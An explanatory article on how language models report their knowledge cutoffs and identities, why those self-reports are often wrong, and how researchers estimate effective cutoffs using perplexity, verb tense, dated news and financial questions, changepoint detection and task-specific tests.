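# What language models say about their knowledge cutoff and identity, and what they actually know

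## What are a knowledge cutoff, a self-report and a model's identity?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that a developer trains on a very large body of text ending at some date. The model's knowledge cutoff is, loosely, the date after which it has learned nothing about the world. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. When a user asks an assistant for its cutoff date or the name of its model, it will usually give one. These answers are self-reports, and they are often wrong.

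The errors matter to people who rely on the answers. An analyst testing whether a model can forecast share prices has to choose a period that the model has not read about. In ordinary use, people may also not notice that a model's knowledge is out of date. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers called for action. The model answered from older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had made 15 µg/dL its limit in February 2024.

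### How developers build and serve a model

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest phase. The developer runs books, news articles, code and forum threads through the network and adjusts it to predict what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that the network learns facts because accurate prediction requires them, much as continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires multiplication. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any voice.

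Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) documents the steps for one open model, OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to imitate the responses in example conversations, using a collection of 939,104 prompts. Ai2 then trained the model on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other, to make the better kind more likely. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and training reinforced those that earned a reward. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Ai2 used a fixed rule to check each answer, whereas older methods use a second model that has learned to score responses.

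After training ends, the network doesn't change until the developer trains it again, so anything newer has to reach it as text in the conversation. Much of that text comes from the system prompt, a set of instructions and facts that the developer or operator places before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the web, desktop and mobile apps for Claude start every conversation with a system prompt, and that updates to this prompt don't apply to the API, the interface through which other people's programs call the model. A programmer who uses the API and writes no system prompt therefore reaches the same network without those instructions and facts.

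That briefing can include the model's identity and knowledge cutoff. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* gives the model's name and family, the current date and a date for the end of its reliable knowledge, the end of January 2026. It also tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to someone from today. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage from a later prompt, for Claude Opus 5, about two other Claude models, which Anthropic withdrew for about three weeks in June 2026 to comply with export controls. The prompt notes that these events came after the training data ended, so Claude knows about them "only from this notice". If Claude answered a question about the withdrawal correctly in the chat app, the answer would therefore show nothing about what the network had learned in training.

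### The assistant as a trained character

A base model can continue a speech by Barack Obama or an argument between two invented colleagues, and to do either well it has to model the people involved. Post-training teaches it to write mainly one character, the AI Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the result as a model that is good at predicting what this character might say. Marks and colleagues also distinguish the network from the Assistant, comparing them to an author and a character in the author's story.

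On this view, the network answers a question about the training cutoff the same way it answers one about the capital of France, by producing a likely reply for the Assistant to give. It has no log of its own training, so the date in the reply has to come from the system prompt, the fine-tuning examples, or whatever the pretraining text suggests about AI assistants in general.

The comparison also helps explain wrong answers. Marks and colleagues imagine a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be mistaken, or may have the fact wrong too. Similarly, when the Assistant wrongly places its cutoff in 2023, the network may contain detailed knowledge of 2024, or it may contain nothing that would support a better date. The reply alone doesn't show which is true.

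Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and it does not prove that a network holds no information about itself. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries and asked whether it had written them. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for human writing. This is a form of self-recognition, but the model gave about the same probability for summaries by its own base model, and recognising a familiar writing style does not provide a cutoff date or a product name.

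### The dates that people confuse

"Knowledge cutoff" can refer to several different dates. Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how far apart they can lie.

| Date | Meaning | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data cutoff | Date of the latest material collected for training | Not directly observable from outside xAI |
| Vendor-stated cutoff | Date that the developer publishes | November 2024 |
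| Effective cutoff | Date at which knowledge of a given kind of material ends, as estimated from behaviour | About the turn of 2025, for news |
| Self-reported cutoff | Date that the model gives when asked | October or November 2023 |
| Claim boundary | Date after which the model mostly stops saying that it knows particular facts | Pęzik and colleagues did not measure it |
| Release date | Date on which the public gets access | Summer 2025 |

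Pęzik and colleagues measured the date by asking 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scoring each answer from 0 to 2 and looking for sudden drops over time. Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024. Its scores then dropped suddenly on 18 November 2024 and again on 1 January 2025, while the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%. The measured date is within weeks of the maker's date. The model's self-reported cutoff is November 2023 in the paper's text and October 2023 in its table. Both are about a year too early, so a user who believed the self-report would have dismissed a year of news that the model could recount quite well.

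Even a developer's own cutoff date can be ambiguous. Anthropic publishes two dates for each Claude model, so "the cutoff" may mean either the end of the training data or the date, equal or earlier, through which the model has what Anthropic calls reliable knowledge. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data ends in July 2025, but Anthropic describes the model's knowledge as "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. Of three later models in Anthropic's *Models overview*, one has the same date for both, and the other two have dates five months apart.

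A model's effective cutoff depends on what the questions are about. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dated American financial facts, such as monthly inflation figures and closing share prices. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did no better than guessing on facts dated after the second quarter of 2021. On the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues, the same model's last drop in performance came in September 2023. Meta itself gives the cutoff as December 2023. The three dates are compatible, since a model can learn the main news of a month without retaining that month's financial figures.

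The claim boundary and the self-reported cutoff also differ for Llama-3.3-70B. Researchers find the claim boundary by asking a model about many individual facts and noting the date after which it stops saying it knows them. Qian and colleagues, who call this the model-identified cutoff, place it in early 2023 for this model. But when Pęzik and colleagues asked the model for its cutoff, it answered December 2023, the date Meta gives. A model can evidently repeat the official date and still answer questions about individual facts as though its knowledge ended months earlier.

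If a developer publishes a network's weights (the numbers set by training) for anyone to download, that copy cannot contain information from after its release date, so the release date is the latest possible knowledge cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues consider the release date less reliable for models available only through a vendor's API, and Qian and colleagues caution that the version behind such a service may change over time.

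### Maker, family, tier and version

A model's identity also has levels, and errors at some levels are more serious than at others. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic is the maker, Claude is the family, and the number is the version. Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are tiers, which differ in capability, speed and price. An assistant that calls itself Opus 5 when it is Opus 5.5 has made a small error, but naming a different company is the kind of error that researchers call identity confusion.

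A model's maker and family are easy to teach with a few examples, because they are settled before training starts and stay the same from one generation to the next. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) counts about 220 prompts on the model's identity among 940,000 (roughly one in 4,300) in the post-training data of Tülu 3, an assistant from Ai2. These were enough to teach Tülu 3 who made it, but they also led it to sometimes say that Ai2 made other companies' models.

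Tier and version are harder, because the pretraining text will contain little or nothing about a model that does not exist yet, while it may contain a great deal about that model's predecessors. A developer could also write them into the fine-tuning examples. In some cases, though, training cannot teach a model which product it is. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model. Fable is generally available and has extra safety measures, while Mythos lacks those measures and is available only to approved organisations. If the two products run on the same network, its weights cannot encode which of them a customer is using, so the prompt has to supply that information.

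A recent test fits this division. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, with no system prompt, which AI model they thought they were. They named the right family but did not know their tier or version. Variengien presents these as quick experimental results, so the details may change. Users of the ordinary chat apps would seldom notice this, because the system prompt there supplies the tier and version.

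### What it means for a network to hold a fact

If the Assistant's statements are poor evidence of what the network knows, researchers need another way to define knowing. They define it by a test, and three tests are in common use.

The most lenient looks at probabilities. Take a question *q*, its true answer *a* and a set of false answers. The network holds the fact, in this sense, if it gives the truth a higher probability than each rival:

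P(*a* | *q*) > P(*b* | *q*) for every false answer *b*

The tester has to see the network's internal probabilities, which in practice mostly means working with open models. A multiple-choice test avoids this requirement. The tester lists the options, and the fact counts as known if the model recognises the right one. Free recall is the most demanding test, because the model has to produce the answer without being shown any options.

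One network can pass two of these tests and fail the third. Suppose it gives the true answer a probability of 2%, each of three false answers 0.5%, and the phrase "I don't know" 60%. The true answer is four times as likely as each false one, so the network passes the test of probabilities and will probably choose correctly from a printed list. When asked an open question, it will mostly reply "I don't know". Post-training can raise or lower that 60% without changing the ranking of the four answers.

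Each test can also mislead. Qian and colleagues found that some very small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, often chose the first option whatever the question was. The models' multiple-choice scores reflected trouble with the format, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the candidate answers instead, but the models still did no better than chance. Multiple-choice questions can also overstate what a model knows. Pęzik and colleagues mention a question about which of two named players won a tennis semi-final, which a model with no knowledge of the match would get right half the time. Free recall can understate what a model knows, because the model may decline to answer about a period that its pretraining covered, so Pęzik and colleagues counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

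A model's claim to know something is a separate behaviour, and it may not match the model's results on any of the tests. Qian and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the oil company Chevron's closing share price in January 2006, with four prices to choose from. Each price appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. GPT-5 chose the correct price, 59.38, but marked it as a guess. A random choice would pick the correct price one time in four, so this answer alone is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. Stronger evidence has to come from accuracy over many such questions.

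## How can the end of a model's knowledge be measured from its behaviour?

Every method for estimating an effective cutoff gives a model material with known dates and looks for the date at which the model's behaviour changes. Some methods use the probabilities the model assigns to words, which mostly limits them to open models. Others use only the model's answers, which any paying customer can get. Nearly all methods need a rule for turning an uneven series of scores into a single date, and the choice of rule can change the result by months.

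### Perplexity over dated versions of a text

*Dated Data* by Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, as distinct from the date a developer reports. Wikipedia pages change over the years, so a model that learned one month's version of a page should predict that version best.

Perplexity is the usual measure of how easily a model predicts a text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens:

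perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log P(token *i* | all tokens before it) )

Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. It is 10 if the model gives each token that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, and 5 if that probability is one in five.

Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages on Wikipedia and downloaded each page as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Now and then a page turns into a bare redirect for a month, which throws its perplexity far off, so they discarded the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of each month's measurements and averaged the rest. They then rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities from unrelated models are not comparable:

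relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

The month that scores 0 is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Nearby months often score almost as low, so Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a range of likely dates.

News articles need slightly different treatment because they don't change after publication. The researchers collected 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020 and used the first 256 tokens of each. A rise in perplexity once the articles are newer than anything in the training data is the sign of a cutoff.

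The method worked well on models with simple training data. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J are open models that were trained only on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. The Pile contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and all three models had their lowest Wikipedia perplexity around that month. On the *New York Times* articles, perplexity rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web data ends. Model size made little difference. Pythia models with 460 million to 12 billion parameters had their lowest perplexity at the same date, although the smaller ones had bumpier curves. A few hundred pages worked nearly as well as 5,000, and the results became unreliable only when the number was cut to 50.

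The researchers could check the results against the training data, which is rarely possible in this field. They indexed nearly four trillion tokens from public training sets, looked for text resembling each Wikipedia page, and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. Perplexity should be low for months with many copies, and it broadly was.

The check also showed that the perplexity minimum can fall years before the last date in the training data. RedPajama, another open model, had a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 in its training data, yet its perplexity was lowest for mid-2019 because older copies of the same pages outnumbered the new one. The minimum identifies the version of a source that the model reproduces best, so it indicates how out of date the model's account of that source will be.

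### Verb tense and the associative year

English speakers choose a verb tense according to whether a year is in the past or the future. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used this to find the year a model treats as the present. They gave base models prompts such as "In 2021 there", with different years, and recorded the probability of each possible next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future, since English often uses the present tense for scheduled events. These five words accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average in every model tested.

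The associative year is the first year *y* in the tested range for which

P(past | *y*) < P(present or future | *y*)

Suppose that after "In 2021 there", a model assigns 80% probability to the past tense and 15% to the present or future. For 2022 the probabilities are 60% and 35%, and for 2023 they are 40% and 55%. The model's associative year is then 2023.

The researchers applied this rule to 13 base models whose training data cutoffs they could look up. The associative year differed from the cutoff by 0.85 years on average. The perplexity method had an average error of 2.71 years on the same models, using Cheng and colleagues' results for eight of them and the researchers' own runs for the other five.

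The gap comes almost entirely from the newer models. For each of the five models trained on the Pile, the perplexity method gave a date only six months early, which was the correct date for the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For the other eight, it was between three and just over five years early. Part of the gap therefore arises because van Adrichem and colleagues scored both methods on how well they found the end of all the training data, while the perplexity minimum was designed to date a single source. Verb tense is still clearly the better guide for finding that overall end date.

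The reference dates also contain some error. For RedPajama, van Adrichem and colleagues use a cutoff of June 2023, while Cheng and colleagues list its last web crawl as January 2023. For the first OLMo model, van Adrichem and colleagues give February or March 2023, while Cheng and colleagues give June 2023. These discrepancies of a few months are too small to explain a difference of nearly two years between the methods.

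Adding a month to the prompt gives a finer estimate, with an average error of 0.75 years. More than half of that error comes from one model, OLMo2-7B. Its associative year is 2024, but the month-level prompt put its present in January 2029, 61 months after its training data cutoff of December 2023. The other twelve models missed by less than five months on average. The rule depends on where two curves cross, and when the curves run close together, a small change in either can move the crossing a long way. A month-level result that disagrees sharply with the year-level one is therefore suspect.

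Six other openings, including a sentence about a magic show, produced the same shift from past to present tense, so the result doesn't depend on one wording. The researchers also reversed the order, putting the tense before the year, and compared whole sentences such as "The mood was celebratory in 2021" with their present-tense versions. The probability of both forms rose as the year approached the training cutoff and fell sharply there.

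Counts from the training data suggest where the associative year comes from. Van Adrichem and colleagues searched samples of the text used to train OLMo 2 and counted how often each tense followed a phrase like "In 2021 there". Ai2 pretrained OLMo 2 in two stages, and the counts implied a present year of 2020 in the first-stage sample and 2024 in the second. The models' associative years also rose, from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller OLMo 2 model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger. The associative year thus reflects how years are written about in the training text, and does not show which events of a given year the model can recall.

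Facts about recent events were a much worse guide to the present year. The same researchers asked OLMo 2 models for the latest holder of 18 titles and posts, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the correct answer for 2023 only 4% of the time. They named a real but earlier holder 81% of the time, and the other 15% of the time they named nobody who had ever held the title or post. A model's training data may well include the newest holder, but it contains far more about all the earlier ones, and the word "recent" in the question does little to make the newest a more likely answer. A question that names the event or its date avoids this problem.

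### Dated news questions and changepoints

LLMLagBench, the set of 1,713 news questions from Pęzik and colleagues, can test commercial models because the questions can be asked in ordinary conversation, without access to the model's probabilities. The researchers began with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by story. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to draft about 8,400 questions, then reviewed the drafts by hand and kept those that nobody could have answered before the news broke. For example, they kept a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. They rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because anyone could have answered it from a calendar. The final set has about seven questions for each week.

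Each model gets every question with an instruction to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to admit when it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then compares the reply with a reference answer and gives 0 for no overlap, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full match. To test this automatic grader, two people graded the replies to 500 of the questions. The researchers compared the grades using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

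κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The grader's kappa was 0.81 with one person and 0.83 with the other, which is good enough for averages over many questions, though individual grades can still be wrong. In the researchers' example, a model is asked for the date in March 2025 when the boxer George Foreman died, and it replies that he is still alive. The grader might give that reply credit because it sounds reasonable.

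#### How PELT finds a break

The scores, put in order of event date, form a noisy series of 0s, 1s and 2s. To find sudden drops in it, Pęzik and colleagues use an algorithm called PELT, for Pruned Exact Linear Time, which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, introduced. PELT divides the series into segments so as to minimise

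total cost = Σ C(segment) + β × *m*

Here *m* is the number of breaks, called changepoints. C measures how badly a single level fits the scores in a segment, for example by adding up their squared distances from the segment's mean. The penalty β is added once for each break. Without it, the best division would put a break between any two neighbouring scores that differ.

Take six invented scores in date order, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0, and set β at 1.

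| Division | Misfit | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 4.83 | 0 | 4.83 |
| One break, after the third score | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Three breaks, which also isolate the single 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.00 |

The division with one break has the lowest total, so the algorithm reports a drop after the third question and treats the stray 1 as noise. A larger β would make it less likely to report a break, and with any value above 4.17 it would find none in this series.

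Trying every possible division of 1,713 scores would be hopeless, so PELT builds up the answer step by step. Let F(*s*) be the lowest cost, up to a fixed constant, for the scores up to position *s*. The last break before *s* must lie at some earlier position *t*, so

F(*s*) = the minimum over *t* < *s* of [ F(*t*) + C(scores *t*+1 to *s*) + β ]

Pruning saves further work. When C is measured in squared distances, once F(*t*) + C(scores *t*+1 to *s*) is at least as large as F(*s*), a last break at *s* will always do at least as well as one at *t*. The algorithm can then drop *t* from every later search without losing the best division. Killick and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this makes the computing time grow only in proportion to the length of the series. Speed hardly matters for a series this short, but PELT is still useful because it finds the exact minimum and doesn't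 need the number of breaks to be set in advance.

#### Claude Sonnet 4 and the problem of refusals

PELT found two breaks for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in February 2023 and December 2024, but such results can be hard to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues report the mean score and the share of refusals for each segment. The last column below is calculated from those numbers, on the assumption that every refusal scored 0.

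| Period of the events | Mean score (0 to 2) | Refusals | Mean score on questions it tried to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | about 1.75 |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | about 1.75 |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | about 1, from very few answers |

The later break is clear on the public leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain. The model's monthly average fell from 1.21 for events of November 2024 to 0.73 for December and 0.23 for January 2025, and it was 0 for every month from February to October. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 is within about a month of this break.

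The break in February 2023 is less clear. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first round of pretraining may have ended around then, with a more limited selection of text added later. But the answers the model gave were just as good after the break as before it; the model just refused more often. It may have refused because it had less knowledge of later events, or because post-training had made it more likely to refuse questions about recent events that it could have answered. Refusals and wrong answers both score 0, so this ambiguity shows up only when refusals are counted separately.

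The February break also calls for caution because, in the same results, PELT put a break between 19 and 26 February 2023 for at least eleven models from nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. So many developers are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same week. A shared cause seems more plausible, such as a change in the web text available to all of them or a run of harder questions from March onwards. The questions do vary in difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 0.79 for August 2021, compared with 1.34 for July and 1.39 for September, and Claude Opus 4.5 also scored lower for that month.

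PELT also assumes that performance changes in steps. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fits this assumption well. Its scores stayed between about 1.6 and 2 for nearly four years, then fell to 0.63 in December 2024 and 0.14 a month later. Claude Opus 4.5 declined more slowly, from 1.50 in December 2024 to 1.09, 0.62 and 0.21 over the next three months, and it still got a few answers right in April and May. PELT places Opus 4.5's break in January 2025, but the same scores would give a later date if the cutoff were defined as the last month the model knew anything about.

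Lucky guesses and grading errors seem to do little harm. Pęzik and colleagues examined a version of a Mistral model that other developers had trained further and that rarely refused to answer. It got full marks on only 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, and PELT still found the boundary. The original Mistral model refused nearly all the questions about 2025 and got all 15 that it attempted wrong. Despite this difference, both models produced a long run of low scores after their cutoffs, which is all that PELT needs.

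PELT cannot find a cutoff for a model that knows very little, such as Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which averaged 0.04 over the whole period and showed no break. The leaderboard's questions also stop in October 2025, so they cannot locate the end of knowledge for a model such as Claude Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026 according to its system prompt.

### Multiple-choice facts and a midpoint rule

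The financial benchmark from Qian and colleagues uses multiple-choice questions instead of open ones. Its 2,226 facts date from 1999 to 2026 and include economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. For a numerical fact, the model chooses among four values spaced roughly as far apart as the series usually moves in a month. For an interest-rate decision, it chooses among a rise, a cut and no change. A separate version of the test records whether the model claims to know the answer, but this is not used to estimate where its knowledge ends.

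A model can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing anything about the month in question, because many economic figures barely change from month to month. Suppose a share closed at $55 and the options are $50, $55, $60 and $65. A model that picks the option nearest the previous month's price will be right if that price was $56, but if it was $62, the model will pick $60 and be wrong. Repeating last month's value works whenever the change is smaller than half the gap between options. Qian and colleagues found that this was true of 47% of their numerical facts, and they excluded those facts when measuring knowledge.

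Interest-rate decisions needed a different correction because "no change" is the right answer in 78% of months. The researchers calculate accuracy separately for rises, cuts and months without change, then average the three. A model that always chooses "no change" gets 100% on one kind of month and 0% on the other two, so it averages one third. After both corrections, 1,340 facts remain, and a model that guesses at random would score about 0.27.

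To get a date from these scores, Qian and colleagues compare recent accuracy with the model's own earlier performance. They take its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 as a baseline and set a threshold halfway between that and chance:

threshold = (baseline accuracy + 0.27) / 2

A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter for which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold. For example, a hypothetical model with a baseline of 0.75 would have a threshold of 0.51.

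| Quarter | Accuracy | Average with the quarter before | Above 0.51? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | Yes |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.66 | 0.68 | Yes |
| 2024 Q3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | Yes |
| 2024 Q4 | 0.34 | 0.40 | No |
| 2025 Q1 | 0.28 | 0.31 | No |

The rule puts the end of this model's knowledge in the third quarter of 2024, although accuracy in that quarter alone was already below the threshold. Averaging can therefore make the estimated date slightly later, but it also makes the estimate steadier. Recent quarters contain only about 29 usable facts each, so chance alone would often move a quarter's accuracy by about nine percentage points.

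For OpenAI's GPT-5, the rule gave the third quarter of 2024, which matches the company's stated cutoff of September 2024. When the researchers lowered the threshold to a third of the way up from chance, the results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved by at most one calendar quarter. Even lower thresholds made the estimates unstable, because random variation could push a model's accuracy back above the threshold long after its knowledge had ended.

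A more demanding check used the very small models that did no better than chance in this benchmark. Their true cutoffs, from 2014 to 2022, were known because their developers had stopped the training data at the end of a chosen year. Across eleven such models, accuracy before and after the cutoff differed by about four percentage points at most, and no difference was distinguishable from zero. The models recalled too little for a drop to be detectable. The method dates the end of *recall* for one kind of fact, so it needs a model that recalls a good number of those facts. Accuracy that stays near 0.27 throughout gives no information about when the training data ended.

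### A cutoff measured on the task itself

A general estimate may still be wrong for a particular use. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) deals with tasks set in the past, such as giving a model the economic data for September 2008 and asking for trading ideas. If the model remembers what happened next, its ideas will look better than they are. The test is therefore designed to find when the model's knowledge of such outcomes ends.

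For each month from January 2005 to June 2026, the test gives the model only the date and asks which way things went. It asks 20 times, with sampling set so that answers can vary, and counts the replies that offer a recalled outcome. The behavioural cutoff is the last month in which more than 2 of the 20 replies do so. Because a model could keep giving confident guesses indefinitely, Jia accepts the date only if the recalled outcomes for earlier months were right more often than chance. Three small Llama models failed that condition, with hit rates between 43% and 50%, so the test reports no cutoff for them.

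The remaining twelve models had measured cutoffs between December 2023 and October 2025. Seven of them also had an official cutoff date. The measured date was three to eight months earlier than the official one for five models, the same for one, and a month later for one. A developer's date may therefore be later than the end of the model's usable knowledge of these outcomes.

Using the wrong cutoff date can change a conclusion. In another part of the test, Jia showed models economic data with the dates removed and asked them to work out the month. One model named the right year in 11 of 16 usable cases from a period that was supposed to lie after its cutoff. However, more than half of that period fell before the model's measured cutoff, so it may have recalled some answers rather than inferred them. For months it could not have recalled from training, it named the right year in only 3 of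 8 cases.

The threshold of 0.1 is a convention, and Jia tested how much the choice affects the results. Moving it anywhere between 0.05 and 0.2 changed the cutoff by at most one month for nine of the twelve models. The cutoff for Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, changed the most, by up to nine months. That model offered an outcome only about a third of the time even for months well within its training data, so the rate had less far to fall. Changing the setting that controls how much the replies vary also moved one model's cutoff by four months.

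### How far the methods agree

Two of the methods were tested on some of the same models, and their results are fairly close. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pęzik and colleagues found the last drop in news knowledge in June 2024, and Jia found that outcome recall ended in the same month. Google's stated cutoff is January 2025. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the two results are September and December 2023. The methods use different questions and rules, so their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

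A smaller model gives a less tidy picture. Three teams have measured Llama 3.1 8B, for which Meta states a cutoff of December 2023.

| Method | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia versions | May 2019 |
| Associative year | 2022 |
| Associative year and month | April 2023 |
| News questions with PELT | March 2023 |
| Outcome recall in HindsightBench | No cutoff, because its hit rate was 50% |

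Van Adrichem and colleagues obtained the perplexity result by repeating the earlier method. That result and both tense results come from the base model, while the news result comes from the version with post-training. Only the month-level tense result and the news result are close together, and both are more than half a year before Meta's date. The Wikipedia result is four years further back because it dates the page versions that the model reproduces best. An estimate is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the method and the kind of material used. Anyone who needs a cutoff for a particular purpose should choose a test whose questions resemble that purpose.

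## Why does a model's knowledge end earlier or later than the stated date?

Measured cutoffs mostly fall before the published ones. Pęzik and colleagues list a developer's cutoff date for 23 of the 35 models they tested. The last drop in news knowledge came before the developer's date for 17 of these models, in the same month for three, and after it for three. The early drops came from a month to more than a year before the published date. The developers' dates may still be right, because a model can train on text from a given month and still learn little about that month.

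### Old pages in new crawls

Web pages make up much of a model's training text. A common source is Common Crawl, a public archive that releases copies of web pages in dated batches called dumps. The date of a dump shows when the crawler fetched the pages, but the text on them may be much older. Cheng and colleagues found that a 2023 dump contains many versions of Wikipedia articles, some dating back to 2016.

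RedPajama predicted Wikipedia's mid-2019 text best, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. This is because more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023. The older versions often appeared several times, while the 2023 copy usually supplied each article only once.

RedPajama's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was only a few months later than that of Meta's first LLaMA model, even though its newest dump was at least two years newer. LLaMA used five dumps from 2017 to 2020, and RedPajama used five from 2019 to 2023. Both models also trained on C4, a cleaned-up dump from April 2019, which pulled their cutoffs towards that date.

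### Duplicates that survive cleaning

Developers usually deduplicate training data, meaning they try to remove repeated text, but Cheng and colleagues found that many copies get through. A filter for identical passages will keep two versions of an article that differ only in their citation numbers. C4's developers kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, yet C4 still contains a pair of documents that differ only in their spacing. RedPajama's web data still contained exact duplicates after its developers deduplicated it by paragraph.

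FalconRW, another open model, was trained on web data that ran until February 2023. Its developers excluded every page on Wikipedia's own site because they planned to add a curated copy to later models. FalconRW still learned Wikipedia articles from other websites that reproduced them, and it best predicted Wikipedia text from around January 2020.

Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design. One set of Pythia models was trained on the original Pile and another on a deduplicated version. Without the extra copies, the sharp minimum in March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier, because older copies in the web data had more influence. A developer who wants a model to know the newest version of a source may therefore need to repeat that version in the training data.

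The researchers could trace these causes only because the training data was public. Team member Marc Marone says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that they also analysed some closed models but could not verify the findings. Commercial developers disclose much less. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* describes developers' legal duty to publish a summary of what a model was trained on. But the Irish research group AIAL found in its review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), that most developers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far old copies affect these companies' current models.

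### Thin coverage of recent months

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. Suppose an event gets 1,000 web pages in its first month and 200 more in each later month. If a developer collects its data at the end of June, an event from early January will appear on 2,000 pages and one from early June on 1,000. An event from the last days of June may appear on only a few dozen. Repeated crawls widen the difference, because pages from January can appear in several crawls and pages from June in only one.

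A model's knowledge should therefore fade over its last few months, as Claude Opus 4.5's news scores did. Larger models can generally retain a fact from fewer mentions, so if the data covers the last months thinly, a smaller model's knowledge should fade earlier. Pęzik and colleagues tested three pairs of open-weight models, each pair from the same generation and with the same published cutoff.

| Models | Published cutoff | Last drop, larger model | Last drop, smaller model |
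|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70B and 8B | December 2023 | September 2023 | March 2023 |
| Gemma 3, 27B and 4B | August 2024 | May 2024 | January 2024 |
| gpt-oss, 120B and 20B | July 2024 | September 2023 | July 2023 |

The smaller model's knowledge ended earlier in every pair. The same was true of two commercial pairs with matching cutoffs, GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3 Haiku, though their developers don't publish the models' sizes. The evidence is modest because there are few pairs and the small models scored so low that their drops are harder to date. The result differs from the perplexity results for Pythia, where size made little difference. Perplexity picks out the version of a text with the most copies, which is the same for every model trained on that data, whereas answering a question depends on how much the model retained.

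OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model has one of the widest gaps between the stated cutoff and the drop in its score. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff OpenAI states. It refused only 32% of the later questions, so most of its low score came from wrong answers.

### Different kinds of fact

Some kinds of fact also get far fewer mentions than others. This helps explain why Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge of the news lasted until September 2023, but its knowledge of American financial facts only until mid-2021. Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for the model. Qian and colleagues found a smaller gap in GPT-4o, whose financial knowledge ended in the first quarter of 2023 and whose news knowledge lasted until October 2023, OpenAI's stated cutoff.

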